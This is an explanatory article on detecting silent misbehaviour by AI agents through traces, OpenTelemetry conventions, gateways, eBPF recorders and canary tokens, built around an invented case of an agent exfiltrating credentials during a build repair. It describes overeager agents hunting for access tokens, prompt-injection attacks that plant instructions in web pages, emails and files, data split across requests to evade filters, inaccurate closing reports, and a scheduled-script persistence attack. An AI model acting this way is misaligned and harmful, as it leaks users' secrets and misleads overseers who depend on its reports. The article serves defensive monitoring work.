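# Trajectory telemetry and canary tokens for detecting silent misbehaviour in deployed AI agents

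## Silent misbehaviour and why request logs miss it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, in a loop until it judges its task done. The model produces only text, and some of that text is a request to use a tool. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The harness also decides when the loop stops. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines the harness more briefly as the code that runs the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

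A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first instruction to stop. Some runs last minutes, while OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions unfold over hours, days or weeks. The trajectory of a run is the ordered sequence of everything the agent read, decided and did, along with the effects. A trace is the linked record that somebody kept of the trajectory. This distinction is useful, though many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, including Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. Telemetry is data that a running system emits, or that instruments collect about it, for monitoring.

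Most software services already keep a simpler record, called a request log. Each line covers a single call to a model or another service and gives the time, status, size and cost, and sometimes the text. The log is useful for billing and for finding out why a service was slow.

Silent misbehaviour is an unauthorised action that produces no error, no refusal and no visible flaw in the agent's result. Every request in the run can succeed and the final answer can be right, so the request log may give reviewers no reason to investigate.

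### An invented example: the build repair

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program. The build fails because the project's list of outside libraries contains a wrong version number. The agent takes 400 steps, each consisting of one call to the model and, in all but the last, one tool action that the harness carries out. At step 212, the agent reads a file of credentials (passwords and access keys) that it does not need for the repair. At step 230, it sends part of that file to an address outside the company. This is exfiltration (moving data to a place or person not entitled to it). The agent then carries on with the repair, and at step 400 it correctly reports "build fixed".

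The request log for this run has 400 lines, one for each call to the model. The table below shows six of them, with invented figures. The last column is not in the log. Tokens are the word fragments that model providers use to measure text.

| Step | Time | Status | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost | What the agent did (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 10:45:12 | 200 | 61,200 | 140 | 6.2¢ | opened the build settings |
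| 212 | 10:45:31 | 200 | 61,900 | 95 | 6.2¢ | read the credentials file |
| 213 | 10:45:58 | 200 | 62,300 | 180 | 6.3¢ | started the build again |
| 229 | 10:54:20 | 200 | 70,100 | 210 | 7.1¢ | ran one group of tests |
| 230 | 10:54:47 | 200 | 70,800 | 160 | 7.2¢ | sent part of the file to an outside address |
| 231 | 10:55:09 | 200 | 71,000 | 120 | 7.2¢ | edited the list of libraries |

Status 200 is the web's code for a successful request, and all 400 requests succeeded. The model service received text and returned text. The code doesn't cover what the harness then did with that text. An agent can therefore return 200s throughout and still do harm, as the head of a monitoring company says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it follows from what a status code is.

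Cost doesn't reveal the misbehaviour either. An account of running agents in production, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, lists what standard monitoring checks: whether the service is up, how fast it responds and whether there are errors. For agents, it adds an alert for any session that costs some multiple of that agent's recent average. This catches an agent stuck in a loop, but two stray steps in 400 are only half of one per cent of the run, well within the ordinary variation between repairs.

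If the log also keeps the text of each call, it holds part of the evidence, but that evidence is spread across separate lines. Line 212 contains a command to open a file, which coding agents do routinely. Line 230 contains a command that contacts an outside address, which they also do whenever they download a library. The second command need not show the secret, since it can refer to a copy that the agent saved between the two steps. Step 230 is wrong because it sends data from the file opened at step 212, and the task called for neither action. No single line records that connection. OpenAI reached the same conclusion from internal use of a long-running model, where each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

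If a clumsy agent pasted a complete access key into a web address, a filter that searches each log line for keys would probably find it. But even a plain leak can be spread over several lines. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent split sensitive data across several outgoing requests, and their measure of how much leaked in any single request fell by 73%.

### Crashes, refusals and mistakes within the task

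A crash or a refusal would have given someone a reason to investigate. If the build tool had crashed at step 212, the log or the harness would have shown an error. If the agent had refused to continue, the developer would have had an unrepaired build and a message explaining the refusal.

An honest mistake within the task is harder to separate from silent misbehaviour, because it can be just as quiet. For example, an agent might change the wrong version number and break a feature that no test covers. The developer authorised this work, even though the agent did it badly. Most research on "silent failures" concerns such mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into successes, clean failures and silent failures, where a silent failure takes effect at the wrong target without raising any signal. Pathak and colleagues look for agents that drift from the expected path,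 repeat themselves or run into errors. Their detectors reached accuracies of up to 98%, but none of their labels marks an action as unauthorised.

An agent can fail without triggering any automated alert. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in Wu's own personal-assistant agent. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, but every automated indicator stayed green during the failures, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed. In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by looking at the output and seeing that something was wrong. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because they come from one system and Wu selected the incidents for being silent. They do suggest that people rely on reading the output when automated checks miss a failure. That would not reveal the problem in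 the build repair, where the result is fine.

Checking the result more rigorously does not help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", where an agent reports completion although the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly declare a task complete. The natural remedy is to ignore the agent's closing message and inspect the system. For a flight-booking agent, an example Anthropic gives, this means checking whether a reservation exists in the database. The build repair would pass this kind of check, because the build works and inspecting it does not show that data has left the company.

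*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but was not secure. A reviewer could find those flaws in the delivered code, but the harm at step 230 is in the agent's action and leaves no trace in the finished code.

All this depends heavily on what "unauthorised" means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent that uses a strict reading, under which the user's request sets what is authorised and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this would make most of the 400 steps unauthorised, since the developer named none of them. In practice the check allows file reads and edits inside the project, and applies the strict reading to actions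 that could do more damage. Some cases are therefore unclear, and some disputes about whether an agent misbehaved will really be disputes about what its user meant. The build repair is a clear case, because asking for a working build does not authorise the agent to send credentials to a stranger.

### An outsider's instructions or the agent's own initiative

Someone may have tricked the agent at step 212, or the agent may have exceeded its task on its own. These are the two sources of silent misbehaviour, and the developer's log would look the same in either case.

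In the first case, an outsider diverts the agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The documentation page for one of the libraries might contain a line telling any agent to "verify access" by posting the contents of the credentials file to some address. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, because of this, developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection properly (reported in Help Net Security, 2026, *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*).

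In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such attacks can also stay hidden, using a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no clue of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, so the user receives a normal-looking summary without the deadline. About 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of about 272,000), ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually cannot, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of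 this type.

The models in that competition are about a year old, and some newer ones do better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a comparable setting. Anthropic sells one of the products compared, and a fixed set of 72 scenarios is a weaker test than an attacker who keeps trying.

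Lan and colleagues asked an agent built on a small model to summarise web pages with instructions planted in their metadata. They counted leaks at the receiving end rather than relying on what the agent said. About 89% of 480 runs leaked, and checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks, so in around 400 runs a user would have seen an ordinary summary. The researchers had given the model the secrets directly, so the leak rate is weak evidence about stronger agents. The problem with output checks applies more widely, because the leaked data never appeared in the output.

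In the second case, the agent oversteps on its own to finish its task, with no outsider involved. It might have hit a login error while downloading a library, looked for a key that would work, and tried what it found on an outside server. Anthropic lists a very similar case from its internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other access tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company calls such behaviour overeager and notes that it is tricky to catch, because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user allowed.

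Little is known about how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in some Claude Code sessions that a safety system had already flagged: 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The share of all sessions is presumably far lower. Rates are higher when researchers set out to tempt agents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's Siren test, recent Claude models reached or looked outside their permitted area in 21–32% of scenarios, though in about 2% or less when their instructions spelled out the rules.

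Anthropic distinguishes four causes, adding honest mistakes about how far an action reaches and models that pursue their own goals. An agent that deletes a shared database believing it was a test copy has still done something nobody authorised, so it belongs with the agents that overstep by themselves. A model with its own goals belongs there too, though the company said it did not then see this in practice. "Misbehaviour" here describes the action, whatever the agent's intent.

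### Why detection is needed beside prevention

Prevention stops an action before it takes effect, while detection alerts somebody after it has happened. In the build repair, prevention would mean making the credentials file inaccessible to the agent or having the harness block the transmission at step 230. This is plainly better than learning of the loss afterwards, and there is little reason not to use a firm boundary where one is available.

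But checks on single actions still miss some misbehaviour. In the automatic check as Anthropic first described it, a second model reviews risky actions before they run, but plain file reads skip review because they change nothing. Step 212 would therefore probably have passed. The second model would have reviewed step 230, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The 17% figure is rough because it rests on about nine misses. Human approval did worse in a later Anthropic experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, compared with 89% for the automatic check.

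Detection has to deal with actions that were not blocked. It cannot bring the file back, but a company that learns of step 230 within minutes can cancel the exposed keys before anyone uses them. After two months, it is probably too late. The detection delay is the time between an unauthorised action and the moment somebody responsible learns of it. Who receives the warning also matters. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents that received a plain warning about a faulty result still reported that result in 64.4% of runs. Those agents were careless with a number rather than acting without authorisation, but sending an alarm only to the agent still looks like a poor design.

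Two methods can detect the theft in the build repair without waiting for an error or a bad result. The first records the whole run and analyses it as a sequence, so that the file read at step 212 and the transmission at step 230 are examined together. The second plants a canary token and raises an alarm when something touches it. A canary token is a decoy, such as a fake access key, that has no legitimate use, so only a misbehaving agent would touch it.

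## What the record of a run must contain

A reviewer trying to connect step 212 of the build repair with step 230 needs to know what each command was, what it touched and what the agent had read beforehand. A trace can record this, along with the identifiers that link events. Each timed operation in a trace, called a span, has a name, a start time, an end time, descriptive fields and a pointer to the operation that caused it.

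### The events and what each makes visible

For each model call, the trace should also record the exact model version, the settings, the standing instructions and everything else the model received. The version matters because a provider can answer a request for a general model name with a particular dated release. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common telemetry formats, has one field for the model the software requested and another for the model that answered (Greptime, *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, 2026).

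The model's full input is usually the best evidence of why an agent did something. In the build repair, the developer could check what the model had received by step 212. If the input included a documentation page with a hidden instruction to post the credentials, the cause was probably prompt injection. If it contained no request for credentials, the agent probably looked for them on its own. Jannik (2025), in *AI Agent Observability, Tracing & Evaluation with Langfuse*, a guide to one company's tracing product, notes that two runs with the same user request can diverge purely because the rest of the input differed. Some doubt about the cause remains even with the full input, because traces do not expose a model's private reasoning.

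The record of a tool call should include its arguments, because the tool's name is rarely enough. A coding agent does much of its work through one command-line tool, so reading the credentials at step 212 and restarting the build at step 213 may appear under the same name. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes a trace format in the company's model-serving software that keeps the names and identifiers of tool calls but deliberately omits their arguments. NVIDIA calls the output profiling data, "not an audit log". An engineer can use it to find slow tools, but someone investigating the build repair would see that the agent made 399 tool calls but not which files or servers they targeted. The record should also include each call's results, which show whether the file contained keys and whether the outside server accepted the upload. Jannik also recommends recording which tools the agent had available,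 so that a reviewer can notice when it passed over the obvious choice.

Some agents have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts a single run. Suppose an agent summarises a web page on Monday and saves a planted instruction to "verify access" before every repair. On Thursday, it reads the note during the build repair and follows it. Thursday's trace contains no web page, so the theft looks like the agent's own initiative. To find the real source, a reviewer needs the note's identifier, the run that wrote it and the run that read it. A draft by nagkumar91 (2026) for recording one memory library includes a note's identifier and scope (one user, one agent or one session). It also distinguishes updates that merge with old text from updates that overwrite it. If an overwrite destroys the planted instruction, the trace may hold the only copy.

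An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent with its own input and loop. The main agent may receive only a summary of the work. If a sub-agent had copied the credentials, the main agent's record might contain only "checked the deployment settings". The trace must therefore include the main agent's instruction, the answer it received and every event inside the sub-agent's loop.

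An approval record should hold the exact text the person saw, their decision, the time and the identifier of the action that then ran. Without the identifier, an approval for one command could seem to cover another. Even a complete record is weak evidence of informed consent, because the person may not have read the text before approving. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers let a dangerous command through.

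A useful record names both the agent and the person it acted for, because agents often act through their user's own account. If the build agent does this, a file server will record step 212 as the developer opening a file that the developer is entitled to open. A useful record also gives the permissions in force at that moment, since an administrator may have changed them by the time anyone investigates. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial gateway that logs each tool call with the identity used and a status of completed, error or denied by policy. The denials are useful evidence because an agent that was refused twice and then found another route to the credentials is more worrying than one that opened the file at the first attempt.

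Finally, the trace should record the changes the agent caused in files, databases and outside services, which can differ from what it requested. The command at step 213 only starts the build, but a build runs scripts that may read other files and contact other servers. The record should list the files opened or changed, the database rows altered, the outside addresses contacted and the amount of data sent. OpenTelemetry's standard fields for web requests and database calls, which predate its work on AI, suit many of these effects. Greptime is right that these fields are meaningless for model calls, but a model call did not cause the damage at step 230.

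### How the events are joined

These events come from several programs, often on different machines. Reassembling them requires each record to carry the run's identifier, its own identifier and its parent's. In Greptime's example traces, one span covers the agent's whole invocation, and the model calls and tool calls are its child spans. A separate identifier for each tool call links the model's request to the action the harness carried out.

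NVIDIA's format extends this to sub-agents. A `session_id` marks the whole run, and a `trajectory_id` marks one chain of model and tool calls inside it. A `parent_trajectory_id` links a sub-agent to the agent that started it. NVIDIA uses "trajectory" more narrowly than most writers do, so a run with a main agent and two sub-agents contains three trajectories. An analyst joins the model and tool records on the session, trajectory and tool call.

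Timestamps put most events in order, but clocks on different machines can disagree, and an agent may start several tool calls at once. NVIDIA therefore tells harness developers to number their tool events in an increasing sequence. The numbering also lets an analyst spot missing records, for example when 531 and 533 arrive without 532. NVIDIA also asks developers to include the start time in the record that closes a tool call, because the record that opened it may have been lost.

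Joining is harder when the tool belongs to a separate service. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to Jannik, an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default. If the build agent used a database tool this way, its trace would show a request and a reply, but the queries the server ran would be in another trace with an unrelated identifier.

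The solution is to send the identifier with the call. A finalised document of the Model Context Protocol reserves three keys for this in `_meta`, the metadata field of each message. The first, `traceparent`, contains the identifier of the trace, the identifier of the calling span and a flag for whether the caller is keeping the trace. The harness writes this value into the message, and the server reads it and makes the calling span the parent of its own. The other keys are `tracestate`, for data specific to a monitoring product, and `baggage`, for any other labels the operator wants to send.

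This works only if both the client and the server support it. Strands Agents, an agent-building kit, adds the identifier to outgoing tool calls. With version 1 of MCP's Python library, Strands' server-side support covers only servers in the same process, while version 2 passes the identifier without extra code. A change that Kludex (2026) submitted to the library adds spans for client and server, but the software records nothing until the operator configures it. Cole has proposed reserving the same keys in the Agent Client Protocol, which connects client programs to agents, so that a trace could begin before the agent does.

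If a service cannot pass the identifier along, Jannik suggests computing it from something that every service already has, such as the number of an external request, so that each service arrives at the same identifier independently. None of these methods works with an outside system that does not cooperate. The server that received the credentials at step 230 will not return a span, so the trace ends at the company's boundary and cannot show what happened to the credentials afterwards.

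### Six records from the build repair

The table below contains six records from the build repair, all with the same run identifier. The details are again invented. In this version, the command at step 212 copies the lines with access keys into a temporary file, and the command at step 230 uploads that file. A fingerprint is a short value computed from content, so identical content always has the same fingerprint.

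| Record | Parent | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 08:59:40 | agent started | request: repair the failing build |
| 530 | 1 | 10:45:33 | tool call (step 212) | copy key lines from `credentials.env` to `/tmp/check.txt` |
| 531 | 530 | 10:45:33 | file read | `credentials.env` |
| 532 | 530 | 10:45:33 | file written | `/tmp/check.txt`, 312 bytes, fingerprint 9c4e |
| 577 | 1 | 10:54:49 | tool call (step 230) | upload `/tmp/check.txt` to 203.0.113.9 |
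| 578 | 577 | 10:54:50 | data sent | 203.0.113.9, 312 bytes, fingerprint 9c4e |

Records 530 and 577 both have record 1 as their parent, which places them in the same run under the same agent, and their times show that the read came before the upload. Hundreds of harmless pairs of steps also fit this description, so the run identifier, parent pointers and times are not enough to distinguish this pair from them.

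The content column shows how the two actions are connected. The agent wrote `/tmp/check.txt` at step 212 and uploaded it at step 230, and the matching fingerprint confirms that the 312 bytes sent outside the company were the ones it had copied from the credentials file. The request in record 1 called for neither action. If the recorder had kept only tool names, the table would show two uses of a command line about nine minutes apart.

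Another run might lack some of these links. If the agent had compressed the file before sending it, the fingerprints would differ, though the file name would still connect the steps. Whatever the agent reads at step 212 becomes part of the model's input, so it could also skip the temporary file and type a key directly into the upload command 18 steps later. A reviewer would then need the full result of the first tool call and the full arguments of the second to find the same text in both. If the agent also encoded the key or split it across several requests, as in Lan and colleagues' experiment, a simple text match would fail. The trace would still show that an agent with credentials in its input had contacted an unfamiliar address, which would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove misbehaviour.

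### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Recording all this would be easier if different products used the same field names. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions define common names and meanings for telemetry fields. OpenTelemetry formed a group for generative AI in April 2024, initially to cover single model calls. According to Greptime, later releases added evaluation results and tool definitions (version 1.38), MCP (1.39) and predefined workflows (1.41).

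In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions into their own repository. They now also cover planning and memory operations. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for a company that sells a compatible gateway, reports that the conventions still have the status "Development" and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Names may still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but software written for earlier versions keeps the old name unless its operator chooses otherwise, so a search for one name can miss agents that use the other.

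OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns each field a requirement level. The table below lists the main fields for invoking an agent. "Opt-In" means the software records a field only if somebody asks for it.

| Requirement level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | type of operation; model provider |
| Required under stated conditions | agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; type of error, if one occurred |
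| Recommended | model that answered; token counts; reason the model stopped |
| Opt-In | standing instructions; messages sent to the model |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also lists tool definitions as Opt-In. Greptime notes that software records a tool call's arguments and results only when privacy policies permit.

With the default settings, the trace of the build repair would have 800 spans: one for the agent, 400 for model calls and 399 for tool calls. The spans would form a tree and record tool names, times and token counts, but not the path of the credentials file or the outside address. The trace would therefore be only slightly better than the request log for finding silent misbehaviour, though an operator who installs a tracing product without changing its settings could easily believe it is much better.

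The conventions also do not cover authorisation. In a commentary, TinyFish notes that the agent's name, identifier and version establish which software ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what constraints. TinyFish found no fields for whether policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it, or what action the approval covered. It explains that the conventions assume the record will be used by a developer looking for bugs. This seems right, and Wang's later survey of the conventions does not mention approvals or permissions either. Operators can add their own fields, but they then lose the common vocabulary for the part of the record that bears most directly on whether an action was misbehaviour.

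To produce records that follow a convention, someone has to find the right places in each agent framework, add code that emits the spans, test it and update it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

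### Volume and sampling

Long runs produce a lot of data. Jannik says that traces with hundreds or thousands of recorded operations are normal for long-running agents, and that some teams have traces with hundreds of thousands. The amount of data also grows because an agent's input gets longer as it works, and the harness resends most of it at every step.

The build repair gives a rough idea of the scale. Suppose the model's input grows steadily from almost nothing to 120,000 tokens at step 400, which roughly fits the request log. The average input is then 60,000 tokens, so the 400 calls together contain 24 million tokens, or 96 megabytes of text at about four characters per token. A company with 10,000 such runs a month would collect nearly a terabyte each month.

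Most of that text is repetition. If the recorder stored each message once and referred back to it afterwards, the same repair would take about half a megabyte, 200 times less. OpenTelemetry used to record one event per message, but in version 1.37 it switched to fields that hold the whole chat history for each call. Greptime says the older events were painful to search and correlate. The newer format makes a single call easier to inspect, but leaves the operator to remove the duplicates by compression or in storage.

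Many operators save money by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. Snowflake, which has a commercial interest because it sells telemetry storage, says that teams often sample or discard agent telemetry and then find gaps when they need the data most. Arithmetic supports the concern. If three of the 10,000 monthly runs involve stolen credentials and the company keeps a random 5% of traces, the chance of keeping at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the recorder instead kept a random 5% of individual spans, the chance of having both step 212 and step 230 from a given run would be 0.05², or one in 400.

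Random sampling works well for estimating an average, such as the typical cost of a repair, because ordinary runs resemble one another, but it is poor at capturing rare events. A common improvement is to wait until a run finishes and keep it if it contains an error, took too long or cost too much. This helps with crashes and loops. But silent misbehaviour has none of those features, so the build repair would be no more likely to be kept than a harmless run.

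Deciding at the start of a run whether to keep its trace is no better. For spans that create an agent, OpenTelemetry lists five fields that can matter for sampling decisions and should be available when the span begins: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These fields would not distinguish the build repair from other repairs. The decision can also affect the tool servers' records, because the flag in `traceparent` shows each server whether the caller is keeping the trace. If the caller isn't, a server that follows the flag will discard its own records too.

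Operators could instead keep every run in which the agent opened a credentials file or contacted a new address. This rule would have kept the record of the build repair. However, it requires the tool arguments to be available until the run ends, and it covers only dangers that somebody anticipated. A safer way to save storage is to keep a compact record of every run, with tool names, file paths, destinations, sizes and fingerprints, and to limit how long the full text is stored. All six records in the table above would fit in a few kilobytes.

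Traces lose records by accident as well as through deliberate sampling. The CNCF account recommends sending spans in the background so that the agent never waits for the tracing service. If that service is unreachable, the company loses telemetry while the agent keeps working. This is sensible for debugging, but if an agent handles credentials, an operator might prefer it to pause when recording fails, and accept some interruptions. How much the surviving records can be trusted depends on where the recorder runs and what the agent can do to it.

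### Retention, secrets and redaction

Operators should keep the compact record for longer than a failure is likely to go undetected. Wu's longest silent failure lasted 60 days, so a company that deletes its traces after 30 days would have had no record of how that failure began. OpenTelemetry does not set a retention period. Wang recommends that before operators turn on content capture, they write a policy on what they keep, where it goes, how long they keep it and who can read it.

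Protecting secrets and personal data is a good reason to keep less of a run. A full trace of the build repair includes the result of step 212, which is the contents of the credentials file. Anyone who can read the trace then has the keys, and an attacker who breaks into the trace store gets them without having to trick an agent. Full traces of ordinary runs also copy personal data from the emails, customer records and medical notes that agents read. An early version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could capture prompts to offer a way to turn capture off, and gave privacy as one of the reasons.

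Greptime describes three ways of handling content. The default is to record none. The operator can also attach it to the spans, which is convenient but exposes it to everyone with access to the traces. The third is to store it separately, with its own permissions and retention period, and leave only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes. NVIDIA similarly has a separate audit feature that can save the inputs and outputs its trace omits, and an investigator matches the two by request identifier.

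Redaction removes secrets before they reach storage, whereas separate storage only limits who can read them. In the CNCF account, redaction is non-negotiable because people will search the audit record during an incident, and a record full of credentials would be a liability. But redaction is permanent, and whoever configures it does not know what a later investigator will need.

Redacting credentials removes little that an investigator needs. After the theft, the company has to know which keys to cancel, and the name of each key is enough for that. A recorder can replace the value with a fingerprint, so that a reviewer can still recognise the same key at step 212 and step 230. The fingerprint should depend on a secret that only the recorder holds. Otherwise someone who obtained the trace could guess a short password, compute its fingerprint and look for a match. Redaction software will also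 miss some credentials that are in an unfamiliar format or that the agent has encoded, so restricted access is still necessary.

The case for redacting ordinary text is weaker, because the text may be the evidence. If a recorder had removed all email text to protect privacy in Dziemian and colleagues' contract-deadline attack, a reviewer would see only that the agent read some messages, marked one as read and wrote a summary. The reviewer would not see the planted instruction and could not tell the attack from a careless omission. Keeping such text in restricted storage for a few months, with a log of everyone who opens it, intrudes more on the people who wrote the emails than redaction would, but it lets reviewers find out what happened.

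## Where the recorder sits and whether the agent can alter the record

An agent that can upload a credentials file may also be able to delete the log entry about the upload. This depends on where the recorder runs. An operator can get the record of a run from four sources: the agent's own account, the harness, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the operating system or network underneath. Records made further from the agent are generally harder for it to alter, but they contain less information about why it acted.

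Out-of-band recording uses an instrument that the agent cannot write to or switch off. The agent's own account never qualifies, but the other three can if the operator sets them up carefully.

### The agent's own account

Most people learn what an agent did from its closing report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that developers, and other agents that take over the work, rely on this report to decide what to do next. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with action logs across 5,851 real developer sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A report referred to only about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

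Much of this omission is presumably innocent, since nobody wants a report that lists all 399 tool calls. But at that rate, a report on the build repair would mention only about 36 of them, so leaving out steps 212 and 230 would look normal. Reports also didn't cover less in sessions that later needed human correction, so low coverage isn't a warning sign.

Reports can also be false. Tang and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding sessions. Some operators also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

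### The harness

The harness assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, so it can record both in full. This makes it the best source for what the agent had read and what it asked for. It can record little of what happens after it passes a command to the operating system. At step 213, for example, it records the command that starts the build and the text that comes back, but usually not the files that the build's scripts open. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of tracing.

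Many coding agents run on the developer's computer, where the harness and the agent's commands may share one user account. If the harness keeps its log as a file in that account, the agent can edit or delete the log with an ordinary command. The agent may also be able to change the setting that sends telemetry elsewhere. The operator can prevent this by running the harness under a separate account or on another machine.

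A harness can also keep a bad record without the agent interfering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. It also found a gap in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left tool calls out of the records of 19 of the 28 runs in one set. The harness never ran those calls, but a security reviewer would still want to know what the agent had attempted.

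### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate program that tool calls pass through before reaching the tool. It can log the arguments and results, and block calls that break a rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such gateways in two agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. If the gateway runs on another machine, the agent cannot edit the log without breaking into that machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a design, in which the agent's side holds no keys or policy.

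However, a gateway records only what passes through it. A gateway for database and email tools would miss the upload at step 230, which is an ordinary command on the developer's computer. A gateway that carries all outgoing traffic would record it, but the operator has to close every other way out. Dai and colleagues did this in 84 of their runs by making a logging proxy the only exit from the agent's network, and no connection bypassed it.

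A gateway can also record an action without showing what is wrong with it. In an attack an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The gateway checked only the destination, Anthropic's address, which had to be on the approved list. Anthropic has since added a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own.

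Anthropic seems to overstate the problem when it says more generally that, once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log shows a successful, authorised call and there is no signal to find. That is true of a log that keeps only destinations and status codes, but a log with a fingerprint of the key would have shown that the upload did not use the session's own key.

### The operating system and the network

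To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore log these actions whichever program requests them, including a script the agent has just written.

On Linux, engineers usually do this with eBPF, which loads small monitoring programs into the kernel and attaches them to chosen events, such as the opening of a file. The kernel checks each program for unsafe behaviour before loading it. Engineers don't have to change the agent or the harness.

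The kernel's record doesn't contain the reason for an action. Opening `credentials.env` looks the same whether the repair requires it or not. AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, adds this context by also capturing the agent's exchanges with the model. It reads them inside the encryption library, before the computer encrypts the request and after it decrypts the reply. It links actions to replies using three clues: whether the acting program descends from the agent, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether the two contain the same file name, address or command.

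One AgentSight test closely resembles the build repair. The researchers told an agent to build a project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, apparently as a step in the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model read those 37 and identified an attack. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary use.

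Linking by time and descent fails when an agent leaves something behind to run later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, had an agent add a script to the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection for an attacker. The scheduler does not descend from the agent, so the list of running programs does not link the two. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. The label led back to the model exchange that had produced the script. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss this attack, but they leave a side-by-side test for later. They also have not measured how often labels spread to harmless programs.

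*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly passes labels through files. It recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs of one scripted scenario, while a harness-level trace of the same work covered only what happened inside the agent's own software. Agent-Warden does not yet follow network connections, so in the build repair it would record the copying of the keys at step 212 and the later reading of `/tmp/check.txt`, but not the transmission.

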